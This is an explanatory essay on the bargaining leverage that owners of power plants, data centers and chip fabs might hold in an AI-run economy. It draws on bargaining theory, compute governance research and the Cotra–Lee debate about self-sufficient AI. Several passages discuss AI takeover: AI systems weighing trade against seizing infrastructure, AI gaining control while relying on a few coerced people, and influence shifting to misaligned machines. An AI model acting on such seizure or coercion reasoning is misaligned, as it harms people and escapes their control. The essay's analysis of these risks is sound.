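# The leverage of those who own power plants, data centers and chip factories in an AI-run economy

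## What the owners could withhold, and what makes a refusal count

In an AI-run economy, artificial intelligence (AI) systems and the machines they direct do most productive work, and employers seldom need people as workers. No such economy exists yet. One worry is that workers would lose bargaining power in it. They have had a say over pay, conditions and laws partly because they could stop work, but a strike would stop very little if AI systems did the work. AI systems still run on physical equipment that somebody owns: power plants and grids, data centers (buildings full of computers on which AI systems run) and fabs (factories that make the computers' chips). Could these owners still stop anything by refusing to supply power, computing or chips, and if so, what could they gain by threatening to?

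Leverage is the ability to get terms from others because your refusal would hurt them more than it hurts you. A veto is leverage so strong that your refusal stops the activity until you agree.

Workers still have leverage of this kind, even inside the AI industry. In May 2026 nearly 48,000 employees of Samsung Electronics, the South Korean company that makes more DRAM (computers' working memory) than any other, signed up for an 18-day strike. Reuters' *What are Samsung union workers demanding* (2026) reports that they wanted the company to scrap a cap on bonuses and put 15% of its yearly operating profit into a bonus pool. The timing was good because data centers were buying memory faster than anyone could make it. An analyst at the brokerage KB Securities estimated that the strike could disrupt 3% to 4% of world DRAM supply. An earlier one-day action had cut one fab's output by 58% during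 a night shift, according to Thubron's *Samsung offered chip workers a $340,000 bonus to avoid a strike* (2026). The long strike never began, and union members approved a deal with bonuses averaging about $340,000 for chip workers, according to Jacobs's *Samsung averts strike with $340,000 bonuses for semiconductor workers*.

Some memory workers stood to get up to 600 million won, while colleagues elsewhere in the company might get around 6 million. Jacobs attributes the gap to the divisions' different results. It is also roughly what one would expect if pay depended on workers' power to cut off the supply of something buyers badly want, since a walkout by the people who make televisions would not have disrupted data centers.

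Nation Thailand's *More than 40,000 Samsung chip workers threaten 18-day strike* noted that Samsung will remain exposed to labor risk until it can fully automate production. In a fully automated fab, only whoever controls the fab could order a stoppage. South Korean unions seem to expect this. By July, unions in other industries were demanding both a share of profits and protection for their jobs against AI, according to The Straits Times' *Samsung’s $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea* (2026).

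### Electricity, data centers and fabs

The three kinds of infrastructure depend on one another. A data center needs chips from fabs, and it needs electricity whenever it runs. A fab also needs electricity (Samsung's run 24 hours a day), as well as computers to design chips and control the machines that make them. Power plants and grids need chips in their control systems, and in an AI-run economy they would also need data centers to run the AI systems that operate the plants.

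Owners of power plants can hurt the owners of data centers and chip factories much faster than those owners can hurt them. A power station that gets no new chips goes on generating for years. A data center that gets no power stops as soon as its batteries and backup generators run out, and a fab that loses power may also ruin the chips that were partway through production.

These three groups of owners depend on other suppliers, and the main bottleneck can change. In *Energy will decide the AI race*, Quaglione (2026) describes the United States pressing China by limiting exports of advanced chips, and China pressing back through its hold on rare earths, the metals used in chips and magnets. Quaglione expects the bottleneck to move from chips to electricity as AI grows, because data centers are useless without a continuous supply of affordable energy. This is a forecast in an opinion piece,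 but it illustrates how control of a chokepoint (a stage of supply that few parties control and that buyers cannot soon get around) may not last.

### What runs out at once and what lasts

Buyers use electricity as it arrives and can store only a little, in batteries or as fuel for backup generators, so a cutoff affects them as soon as those reserves run out. Chips keep working for years after the fab delivers them, and the fab can no longer control them unless the maker built in a way to disable them remotely. Power sources differ in the same way. A gas plant needs a constant supply of gas, while an installed solar panel works for decades without its maker.

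Suppose an AI company's data center holds 100 chips, each earning 1 a day. The company expects to add 60 chips over the coming year and lose 10 old ones to failure, ending with 150. If the fab refuses to deliver, nothing changes on the first day. By the end of the year the company has 90 chips, 10 fewer than it started with and 60 fewer than planned. If the shortfall builds up evenly, the refusal costs about 11,000 over the year, mostly in lost growth. A power cut lasting the whole year would cost everything the company had planned to earn, about 46,000, with losses starting on the first day. The Samsung estimate of 3% to 4% was likewise a share of new memory supply, and the memory already in servers would have kept working throughout.

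Chips wear out, but they also fall behind, because newer ones do more work for the same electricity. A chip falls behind only if somebody else has newer ones, so a fab owner who cuts off one customer but keeps supplying its rivals does that customer more harm than if the owner cut off everybody, because then the rivals' chips would age too.

A data center's building and machines last, but a tenant uses access to them day by day, and the owner can lock the tenant out within minutes, as fast as a power cut would take effect. The lockout may not hold for long, however. A trained AI model is a very large file, and a tenant who kept a copy can run it elsewhere if another data center has room. If every data center is full, the tenant has nowhere to go, and the owner's refusal is close to a veto.

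### Leverage over whom

In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), the sociologist Richard Emerson criticized his colleagues for treating power as a trait of a person or group. He wrote that saying somebody has power is "vacant" unless one says over whom. The same criticism applies to the common claim that whoever owns the data centers will have the power in an AI-run economy. The owners might face at least three different parties.

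The simplest case is the people and firms that operate AI systems for profit. They want the owners' output and can pay for it, and courts will enforce the contracts they sign. Owners who threaten to cut them off threaten their income, and the two sides can settle on a price.

Owners may also face AI systems that pursue aims of their own. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) assumes for argument's sake that AI systems acquire great power (he guesses they will not seek it insatiably) and asks what would follow for people. He separates power-over, the ability to make others do what they otherwise would not, from power-to, the ability to get things done. An AI system might want a power plant only for power-to, as a means to some end, and have no interest in its owner. The owner's leverage then depends on whether trading for the plant is easier for the AI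 system than taking it.

Bales gives reasons why an AI system might trade with people rather than use force. Force is risky, because people would retaliate and perhaps try to shut the system down, and they could use the AI systems they still controlled. But he also thinks that sufficiently capable systems would have little to gain from human labor and little to fear from human anger. A power plant owner is better placed than a worker, having something besides labor to offer. That advantage lasts only while the AI system does better by buying the plant's output than by seizing the plant or building another. Contracts and property deeds don't obviously affect this comparison.

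Governments and the public would also need what an AI-run economy produces. Owners who shut it down could leave households without light or food, a threat severe enough to give a government strong reason to step in. The Samsung strikers faced a mild form of such intervention when a court ruled that some facilities had to keep essential staff. By Samsung's count, 7,087 people would have had to report for work during the strike.

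In *The AI curse*, the legal scholar Stephen Holmes looks at the same relation from the citizens' side. He argues that every sanction ordinary people have held, whether withholding labor, taxes, sons or votes, depends on somebody needing what is withheld: "Where there is no need, there is no leverage." He fears that elites will come to need citizens less, but finds some comfort in data centers' continuing need for land, water, electricity and local permission. The same rule applies to owners. A fab owner whose customers have learned to do without the fab has lost leverage, just as a laid-off worker has.

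### Splitting the gain from a deal

How much an owner could get from an operator depends partly on each side's fallback, which is what it has if the two make no deal. Suppose AI systems run a business that makes 100 a day with power from the grid. The grid's owner could sell the same power elsewhere for 10 a day, so the owner's fallback is 10. The business's fallback depends on its other sources of power. With none, it makes nothing. With a few generators of its own it might make 40, and with a good power plant on the site it might make 90 after paying the plant's costs.

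The owner will not accept less than 10. The business will not pay more than 100 minus its fallback. Any price in between leaves both of them better off than no deal, and if they split the gain evenly the price lands halfway:

price = 10 + (100 − 10 − the business's fallback) ÷ 2

| Business's fallback | Most it would pay | Gain from a deal | Price | Business keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 | 55 | 45 |
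| 40 | 60 | 50 | 35 | 65 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 90 |

The owner holds a veto only if the business's fallback is 0. If the fallback is 40, the owner can still hurt the business badly, but the business can keep operating. If it is 90, the owner gets 10, which it could have gotten from anyone.

The mathematician John Nash gave a basis for the even split in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). He took "no cooperation" as the zero point, measured each side's gain from there, and set some conditions for a reasonable outcome. No other available deal should be better for both. Removing options that the parties would not have picked anyway should change nothing. Two parties in identical positions should do equally well. The only outcome that meets these conditions is the one that makes the product of the two gains as large as possible. In the grid example the product is (price − 10) × (100 − fallback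 − price), which peaks halfway between the two limits. Nash showed that where the parties can pay each other in money, they end up with the same money profit. He gave bargaining between an employer and a union, and trade between two states, as examples of the problem.

Rasmusen, an economist at Indiana University, points out another, simpler reason to expect a price near the middle. Whoever has the bigger share loses more if talks break down, and so has less incentive to be tough. At a price of 70, the grid owner would lose 60 a day from a breakdown and the business only 30, so the business can hold out more easily. At 55, each would lose 45 a day.

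Nash assumed that both sides bargain equally well and know each other's preferences fully. Real parties don't, and the more patient side tends to do better, so 55 is only a benchmark. Under his assumptions, any improvement in the business's fallback lowers the owner's payment by half as much. In messier cases the owner still loses when that fallback improves, though not necessarily at that rate.

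Even that depends on the kind of fallback. In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) objected to counting any alternative a bargainer has as its no-deal payoff. Their strategic analysis implied that an outside option has no effect on the deal unless the bargainer would really take it, and in their experiment this prediction did well against the conventional one. If the 40 in the grid example comes from generators that the business can run during the dispute, the table holds and the price is 35. If the business can get the 40 only by leaving the grid for good, the price stays at 55, because the business already keeps 45 at that price and the owner knows it would not leave. With an alternative worth 90, the threat to leave is real and the price drops to 10. A mediocre substitute therefore helps a business more in bargaining if it can be used during a dispute than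 if using it means leaving for good.

### Rival suppliers and indispensable ones

Suppose there are two grids, each with enough spare power to serve the whole business and each able to earn 10 elsewhere. If one asks for 55, the other can offer 50 and take the customer, and they can keep undercutting each other until the price is about 10. The business's fallback against either owner is the deal it could make with the other, which leaves it with about 90. This is the same result as in the last row of the table, but without an on-site plant.

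The business still can't make anything without electricity, but neither owner gets more than the ordinary price for it. This holds only if the two owners don't act together, since a single owner of both grids would be back at 55. It also depends on spare capacity. If each grid can carry only half the load, the business needs both and the owners no longer compete.

The split is different when every supplier is indispensable. Suppose the business needs power, a data center and chips from a fab, a different owner controls each, and nobody has a fallback, so the grid owner no longer has its 10. All four parties must then agree before anyone can make anything. If the equal split extends to four, each party gets 25 of the 100, which leaves the business with 25 and the owners with 75 between them. Each share shrinks as the number of indispensable owners grows, so nine owners and one business would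 get 10 each.

If the three owners merged, the rule would treat them as one party facing one other, and their combined share would fall from 75 to 50. This is probably not a good reason to avoid merging, since the model divides income by the number of parties with a veto, regardless of their size. A small firm that is the only supplier of a necessary part therefore gets as much as a giant. A refusal by any one owner also deprives the other two of their income, so an owner who holds out for more than a quarter antagonizes them as well as the business.

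For the fab, the quarter applies only to something new, such as a data center that has no chips yet. With the company that already has 100 working chips, the fab owner can bargain only over next year's growth, which is close to nothing on the first day.

Emerson reached much the same conclusion without the arithmetic. In his account, A's power over B equals B's dependence on A, which grows with how much B wants what A supplies and shrinks with how easily B can get it elsewhere. He asks whether a society values physicists over plumbers because their contribution is more important or because they are harder to replace, and he leans towards the second explanation. He thought an imbalance of power was unstable, because the stronger side is tempted to use its power and the weaker side then tries to escape it.

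He listed four ways out, and each applies to the grid example. The business can reduce its need for electricity. It can find other sources. It can make the grid owner depend on it, for instance by supplying the AI systems that run the grid. Or it can join with other buyers so that the owner has nowhere else to sell, which lowers the owner's fallback from 10 to 0 and the price from 55 to 50.

### Adding time

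The table compares one day with another, but a fallback can improve over time, and mostly it improves because somebody builds something. Replacement time is the time from a refusal until a working substitute is in place. The damage that a refusal does is the output lost over that time, less what stockpiles cover:

cost of a refusal = daily loss × (replacement time − days that stockpiles cover)

Suppose the business has no other power, needs 300 days to build its own plant and has fuel for 20 days of backup generation. The owner's refusal costs it 100 a day for 280 days, or 28,000, plus the cost of building the plant. From day 300 its fallback is 90 and the owner's price is permanently 10. If the business had foreseen the dispute and started building 200 days earlier, the 28,000 would have been 8,000. An owner who wants the threat to work therefore has reason to give no warning, and a business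 that doesn't want to be at an owner's mercy has reason to start building before it is threatened.

Carrying out the threat is also expensive for the owner, which gives up 45 a day compared with a deal at 55 and has lost the customer by the end of the 300 days. Charging 55 could eventually lose the customer even without a threat, because a business that could make its own power for 10 a day has a strong incentive to build a plant. An owner who charges 20 might keep the customer far longer. The owner can therefore use its leverage hard for a short time or gently for longer, but either way the customer can end that leverage by building its own plant.

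A power cut and a fab owner's refusal to supply chips also differ in timing. A power cut does full damage from the day the backups run out, and the damage lasts until another supply is built or connected. A fab owner's refusal does almost no damage at first but more every year, and a new fab takes years to build. It is hard to say in general which is the better threat, though the fab owner's refusal has little effect if the dispute ends within a month.

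### From a price to a say

So far the owners have been after money, but people who hope they will act as a check on AI think they could insist on how AI systems behave or who gets the proceeds. States have long tried to use trade for this kind of influence, and the economist Albert Hirschman wrote the founding study of the practice, *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). He argued that trade gives a country influence because the country can interrupt it, and that the influence is greatest over partners who would find it hard to replace the trade. The economist Barry Eichengreen, who has written on the book's revival, follows Hirschman in calling this the "influence effect" and credits him with inventing the field now known as geoeconomics.

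Hirschman's main case was Germany's trade with its smaller neighbors in central and south-eastern Europe in the 1930s. He insisted that nobody needs to plan such a dependence. Germany had turned to those countries before Hitler came to power, because it was a debtor with a weak currency and they were in a similar position. Ordinary commerce had created leverage that Hitler's government could then use for other purposes. A firm that builds power lines and data centers for commercial reasons could create leverage in the same way.

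*Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* (1988) applies bargaining theory to Hirschman's argument and concludes that unequal dependence does not by itself give the less dependent side political influence. A party that bargains well has already used its advantage to get a better price. To get a political concession as well, it must give up some money, and it will do so only if it values the concession more than the other side values withholding it.

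The grid example shows how this goes. Suppose the owner wants independent inspectors inside the business. Their presence would cost the business 5 a day and is worth 15 a day to the owner. Then both do better with inspectors and a lower price, and the even split puts the price at 45. If the inspectors would cost the business 20, no such deal exists, and the owner takes the 55 and goes without, veto or no veto. The degree of dependence drops out almost entirely. Even against a business with a fallback of 90, the owner could get its inspectors by cutting the price from 10 to just under 5, which more than covers what they cost the business. (The owner would forgo a little over 5 a day and gain something it values at 15.)

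This result is sobering for anyone counting on the owners, because it means their goals matter more than their strength. An owner who cares only about income will sell its veto for income. By 1978, Hirschman had come to doubt that the influence effect was as significant as his book had implied. Still, the argument is about two parties trading at the margin, and it applies less to an owner who finds some use of AI intolerable and will give up any sum to stop it. In that case, the outcome depends on whether the refusal holds.

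How long a refusal would hold depends on how quickly others could replace what the owner withheld. In an AI-run economy, AI systems might do the replacing, possibly much faster than people could. It is also unclear who would be refusing, since the legal owner may be a firm, a state or a single rich person, and someone else may operate the facility. Writers on "gradual disempowerment," the idea that people could lose influence bit by bit as AI systems take over the roles that institutions once needed them for, doubt that owning these facilities would keep anyone in charge of them.

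## The view that owners of physical infrastructure keep a lasting veto

Some writers on AI and the economy expect most people to lose their bargaining power while a small group keeps its own. The group consists of people who run states and leading AI companies, and people who own equipment that everybody else needs. Together with an argument about computer chips, their reasoning gives the strongest case that the owners of power plants, data centers and fabs would keep a veto for good:

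1. AI systems can't work without physical inputs, mainly electricity, data centers and chips.
2. Those inputs have owners, who can refuse to supply them.
3. Law protects the owners, and police and armies back the law.
4. When human labor loses its value, income and bargaining power pass to whoever holds what is still scarce.
5. Owners can use AI advisers as good as anybody's, so nobody can easily trick them out of what they have.

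Owners in this position would resemble the Samsung strikers, except that automation would increase the owners' leverage. The work behind these steps is mostly about other questions, such as inequality, so the veto is an inference from it and not quite a claim it makes.

### Where the wages go

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell explains that the owners of capital (everything productive besides labor) haven't already taken nearly all income because equipment has always needed people to use it. A third hammer adds little when a worker has two hands, so as owners add equipment, each piece earns less and wages rise. The owners' share of income in rich countries has historically stayed between 20% and 40%.

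Robots that can do the whole job would break this pattern. Suppose a robot does exactly what a worker does, and an economy has 100 workers and 50 robots. The robots' owners get a third of all income. If they build robots until they have 900, they get 90%, even though no worker's pay has fallen. Trammell expects the owners' share to approach 100% eventually.

Money would also buy more. Talent is hard to buy today because gifted people are rare and hard to judge, and some won't do work they dislike for any salary. Once an AI system is good at a job, anyone who can pay for the computing can run another copy, so the equipment that runs the copies becomes the scarce resource. But an AI-run economy wouldn't need every kind of capital. It could do without hotels, for example, but would still need factories that make transformers for the grid.

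Christiano (2014), in *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*, asked whether AI would freeze the distribution of wealth. He began with a deliberately crude model in which whoever controls the world's resources also controls what they produce, so a patient investor who owns 1% of everything keeps roughly that share indefinitely. Historically, investors have not kept their shares this way, because the most important resource has been people, and nobody can own the next generation. Somebody with 1% of the world's capital collected only about 0.3% of world output, since most output went to wages. Governments also taxed or seized fortunes, and owners died and left their money to people with different goals.

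Most of these obstacles could disappear once machines do the work, because people can own machines and an AI manager might share its owner's aims and never retire. Christiano listed machines, land, natural resources and ideas as the assets that would then matter. He thought this outcome plausible but "very far from certain."

Neither argument quite shows that owners would have a veto. In Trammell's account, owners do well because robots "will stay useful even as they multiply," but to have a veto, an owner must control something that nobody else can soon supply. Nearly all income could go to the owners of robots and power plants without any single owner being able to stop anything, just as neither of two grids with spare capacity can dictate terms to a customer who can switch to the other.

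The case for a lasting veto is stronger for owners of land and natural resources, since nobody can manufacture much more of either. Trammell puts their share of world income at only about 5%, but expects it to rise towards 100% once solar panels and robot factories have filled the world, which may take a long time. Resource owners may have more leverage than the 5% suggests, because competition among them keeps their income down. A single owner of all the land could charge far more.

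Railroads are another precedent that fits this view poorly. Trammell notes that most of the growth they made possible went to people who bought and sold goods, not to the railroads' engineers or owners.

### Leaders with good advice

Tom Davidson comes closer to claiming that some people's power is safe. His *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough notes, responds to *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, which traces the gradual loss of human influence through the economy, culture and states. Davidson accepts that most people might lose their influence, but he finds it hard to see how the leaders of states and top AI companies would lose theirs "absent misalignment," meaning unless AI systems pursue aims that people didn't intend.

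His main reason is that only dozens of people control the handful of countries and companies that matter. They would deal with each other repeatedly, which makes it easier to keep agreements, and AI could help them coordinate. Truthful AI assistants would warn them if their rivalry was heading for disaster. Even in the worst case, he suggests, leaders could sit in a bunker during a ferocious economic or military contest and afterwards take charge of what their AI delegates had won. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Critics reply that leaders could lose control even if they kept their positions.

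The scarce asset in this argument is command of a state or an AI company, which power plant owners don't have. Everything Davidson says about his examples, Trump, Xi and the heads of AI labs, is consistent with plant owners doing what those people tell them. He also thinks governments could tax AI systems' earnings at more than 50%, and a government that can do that can presumably tax power companies too.

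Trammell claims only that people with the same budget will get AI investment advice of the same quality. A bigger budget may still buy better advice, and he thinks a firm with private knowledge could keep an edge for a while. A large chipmaker could probably get advice as good as its rivals', but a town that owns a small power plant might not.

Owners also have to want AI systems that tell them the truth. Davidson tries to make the best case against his own view by imagining that buyers gradually come to prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down distant dangers. His scenario involves many competing companies and blocs, because he still finds it hard to see a small elite doing the same.

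### Why chips suit a refusal

None of this explains how anyone would carry out a refusal. The most detailed answer comes from research on compute governance, the regulation of AI through compute, which is the processing capacity of the chips used to train and run AI systems. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) was written for governments, but the four properties of chips it relies on would also help a private owner.

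Large collections of AI chips are hard to hide. In 2024 a big system had tens of thousands of chips, could draw as much power as tens of thousands of American homes, and sat in a building that might cover several football fields. This visibility helps a supplier enforce a refusal, which achieves nothing if the customer quietly finds a substitute. Learning what the chips in a building were doing would be harder, and a determined customer might put the building underground.

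Whoever has a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. A published algorithm can't be withdrawn this way because anyone can copy it. Since control over a chip depends on possessing it, data center owners have an advantage over chipmakers, unless the chipmaker builds in a remote off-switch. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a warning by the researcher Lennart Heim that such a switch could put off buyers even in allied countries.

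Suppliers can ration chips much more easily than employers can ration talent, because chips are easy to count and their speed is easy to measure. Instead of refusing a customer outright, a supplier can deliver half of the order, or limit the customer's total computing and check that the customer keeps to the limit.

Finally, few firms supply chips, so a customer refused by one of them may have nowhere else to go. In 2024 the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sold. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing AI chips for data centers. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) still describes the supply chain as extremely concentrated. Any of these companies could hold up the supply of advanced chips, but they would have to share the gains, like the three indispensable owners in the earlier example.

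### How far the chip argument had weakened by 2026

Sastry and colleagues conceded, in a passage quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), that efficiency gains leave AI computing "somewhat less governable" each year. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, collects estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI ability has fallen by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. A model that needs 10,000 chips to train today would need about 370 after three years at the slowest rate, or about three after two years at the fastest. The range is too wide to predict when anyone would lose control, but even the slowest rate would make it hard to withhold a capability for decades.

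Withholding finished models is harder still. Barnett points out that training a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a copy can run on just a few. Some developers publish "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run. The largest are about a terabyte, small enough to fit on an ordinary hard drive.

Open-weight models have also been catching up with closed ones. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that the leading open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models from four to seven months earlier. In its tests between January and September 2025, the lag was six to ten months, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) also finds no visible tendency for closed models to pull away. Losing access to the best closed models would therefore set a company back perhaps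 half a year, provided it had chips to run the open ones.

Similarly, American limits on chip exports have constrained advanced Chinese AI without stopping it, according to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026). Chinese developers can build on open models that American companies trained on chips China can't easily buy.

The gap between open and closed models could widen again, and *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) treats the question as unsettled. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) projects one scenario in which the cost of training a leading model rises from about $1.5 billion in 2026 to between $18 billion and $38 billion in 2030, while the cost of a "good enough" model falls towards $5 million. If that happened, chip suppliers could still decide who has the best AI, but they would have little control over who has AI that is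 good enough.

Most of this evidence, however, concerns whether someone can obtain a capable model at all. An AI-run economy would also have to run models in enormous numbers, which takes data centers full of chips even if the models are freely available. Sastry and colleagues report an estimate by Amazon's cloud business that running finished models, rather than training them, made up 90% of its AI workload.

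The company in the earlier example, which had 100 chips when a fab owner refused to supply it, ends the year with 90 instead of the 150 it expected. If better software doubles what each chip can do, those 90 do as much work as 180 did before, so the company produces more than it did before the refusal. With the deliveries, it would have had the equivalent of 300. The company still produces 40% less than it could have, so the fab owner has something to charge for, but it doesn't have a veto because the company can carry on without the new chips.

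### A dividend is not a switch

Suppose a power company has a million shares and you own a thousand. You get a thousandth of its dividends and votes, but you can withhold almost nothing. Unlike a worker, who takes her labor with her when she quits, you take nothing from the plant by selling your shares. The plant is already built, so it keeps running and the buyer collects the dividends. You could decline to invest in the next plant, though somebody else probably would.

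Greater wealth doesn't necessarily give owners a veto. By Trammell's figures, the richest 1% of American households own 54% of the public stock that households hold, and the poorest half own 1%. But the richest 1% includes more than a million households, which would have to act together to use their holdings as a veto. The investor in Christiano's model who keeps 1% of the world's resources forever may not have a veto either, because refusing to run 1% of the world's power plants stops very little if the others have spare capacity. Somebody much poorer who controlled the only power line into a district full of data centers could do far more damage.

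A person might collect a large part of an AI-run economy's income and have no say over what that economy does. Even a majority shareholder has to work through directors, managers and operators, and the company may have contracts or legal duties to keep the power on. An operator in the control room can cut the supply without owning any shares, at least until someone removes them.

### What depends on law and human command

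Hardly anyone disputes the engineering claim that AI systems need electricity and chips. If machines can do nearly all work and owners keep collecting what their machines earn, economics fairly directly implies that income will shift from workers to owners and that scarce inputs will command a high price. But whether owners keep collecting depends on law and force, so economics can't settle it. Economics also can't guarantee that the owners' AI advisers will be loyal and truthful.

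Trammell forecasts ever-growing inequality if governments don't redistribute heavily, and he proposes a steep tax on capital to prevent it. He also mentions the worry that a state or ruling elite with a robotic army could put down revolts without any popular support. Such an army might guard power plants well for their owners, but whoever commanded it could also take the plants.

Christiano responded to the threat of confiscation by suggesting that machines sharing an owner's aims might win political representation and so protect the owner's share. That is a strange basis for a power company's ownership rights. He also said influence might shift largely to "machines with alien values," a possibility Davidson sets aside with the phrase "absent misalignment."

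Even perfectly secure property rights wouldn't be enough to give owners a lasting veto. A court can stop a rival from seizing an owner's power plant, but it usually won't stop the rival from building another one, and the same robots that make owners rich in Trammell's scenario could build it.

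## The view that the veto ends once AI systems can build and run replacements

Building a power plant still takes many people. Engineers design it, crews weld and wire it, and suppliers in several countries make the parts. If an owner cuts off a customer's power, the customer needs all of these people to cooperate to build a replacement. If AI systems and robots could do this work, the customer would need little besides materials and time, and the owner's veto would last only until the replacement was built.

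In *Self-sufficient AI*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, imagines a population of AI systems that no longer needs human help. With the chips, power supplies, factories and robots that sustain it, this population could go on copying itself indefinitely even if every human suddenly died.

### From the quartz mine to the power plant

To keep itself running, such a population would first need robots to repair and eventually replace the power plants, the grid and the data centers. To grow, it might begin by rewriting its software so that more copies fit on the same chips. Once no more would fit, its robots would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centers and power sources. Over longer periods it would have to find new raw materials and protect itself against dangers such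 as geomagnetic storms, which can knock out power grids. Cotra thinks this would take science well beyond what people know now.

Cotra considers what people have installed as well as what AI systems could do. An AI system might be able to run a power plant through robots while the plant still has no robots and relies on human crews. If the crews died, the grid might fail before the AI system could build the robots it needed. Cotra expects the gap between capability and installation to be short, because AI companies, fabs and the firms that equip them would race to automate as soon as it made production faster and cheaper. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. If suppliers were slow to automate, AI companies could move into the suppliers' business.

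Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. In an October 2025 interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, she said she expects AI systems to beat the best human experts by the early 2030s at anything a person can do remotely from a computer. Those systems could then direct human workers to build robots, and within perhaps a year or two the robots could do the physical work of making more AI systems.

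### Where Cotra and Lee disagree

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, thinks this is far too fast. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in the magazine Asterisk, he and Cotra compare their forecasts. Lee gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. His median forecast is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10% to 20%.

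Lee thinks that once a humanoid robot can do what a person does, it would take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion of them that are cheap and easy to repair. He bases this on machines he has reported on. Six years before the conversation, he visited Starship, a company whose wheeled robots deliver lunches along sidewalks, and wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Waymo has working self-driving cars but will still need years to replace most taxi drivers.

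Factories already make thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of humanoid robots a year, but the robots aren't very useful. Cotra mostly blames their "brains," which AI companies are improving quickly. Lee blames their bodies, particularly their hands. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can pick up something fragile without crushing it, which is much harder for a robot than dancing. Clara Collier, who moderated, said that self-driving cars make up for weak cameras with radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers), and that robot hands might also use senses that people lack. Lee conceded that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if somebody redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs.

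Durability is probably the harder problem. Lee describes a prototype robot that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. If an elbow motor wears out every week, keeping a million robots working takes 52 million repairs a year. Cotra asked whether one could extrapolate if production of good robots were doubling every year. Lee agreed that costs fall predictably as production grows, but he doesn't think repair needs do. He expects companies to keep pairing a cheap specialized machine that does 95% to 99% of a job with a person who does the rest.

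Lee and Cotra also disagree about unwritten know-how. Lee asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know which settings keep a particular machine working. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on this knowledge, since chip production is holding them back and automating it would be profitable. Cotra also argues that a sufficiently capable system could work out a missing skill from textbooks and trial and error, though it would do it badly at first. If Lee is right, fab owners should keep their leverage longer than the owners of solar farms, which depend much less on this kind of knowledge once the panels exist. In a real dispute, though, the experts wouldn't vanish, and a customer could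 try to hire them.

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, but she can imagine a large, mostly robotic industry that needs only thousands. Lee can't, because the remaining tasks are scattered, and somebody has to be at the mine in Chile while somebody else climbs the telephone pole. He thinks the total might be in the millions or far higher. The number also affects who holds power, because millions of people in different countries are hard to bribe or coerce, and any large group of them could stop work. Cotra worries about the stage when AI systems need only thousands or hundreds of people, since a few people acting willingly or under threat could then be enough to keep the systems running.

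Cotra thinks that, as an alternative to robots, highly intelligent AI systems might direct laboratory research that produces tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves, which would bypass much of today's industry. Lee doesn't rule this out, but he points out that engineers who can build airplanes still can't build a bird that lands on a branch. He suspects that matching the body's ability to heal itself could take a new technology and decades of work.

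Lee's examples show that a machine can work well and still spread slowly. But humans were the ones spreading it, and the lunch business had thin margins, so the examples don't show how fast AI systems would build an industry whose products they needed themselves. Cotra's forecast depends on software and physical automation advancing together, and she has no measurement of how far physical automation has come. She says she wants a map of the whole supply chain that shows which tasks people do and which robots do. Both would change their minds if the cost and number of humanoid robots followed a different trend from the one they expect.

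### Whether self-sufficiency is the right finishing line

Cotra chose her milestone with human extinction in mind, since AI systems that killed everyone before reaching it would be destroying themselves. Most owners would lose their leverage much earlier. A customer that still relies on people can escape a power company if one other owner will sell to it or enough workers are willing to build a plant.

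Those workers might take their instructions from an AI system. Lee thinks an AI model could in theory run a whole society through people wearing cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots can do everything cost-effectively. He hopes people wouldn't put up with it. But many people already follow instructions from software at work, and a well-paid construction crew may not care whether an engineer or an AI system drew up the plans. Cotra also thinks AI systems could take over the world and keep control of it while still depending on people for important physical tasks.

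The owners' leverage could also last longer than Cotra's milestone suggests. In her thought experiment, people are gone but the power plants still run, whereas owners who refused to cooperate would shut the plants off. An AI population able to maintain every plant on Earth might still be unable to build new ones before its batteries ran down. Owners would then keep a veto, provided that they acted together and could still shut off the plants.

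In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra breaks the milestone into stages. Production of AI systems, from power plants to fabs, reaches "adequacy" when machines alone could barely keep it going. It reaches "parity" when losing the AI systems would slow production more than losing the people would, and "supremacy" when production would speed up if the people left. An owner's position can also weaken gradually. Suppose robots give the business in the grid example a small plant of its own, worth 5 a day if the grid refuses to supply it. The grid owner no longer has a veto in the strict sense, but the price falls only from 55 to 52.50.

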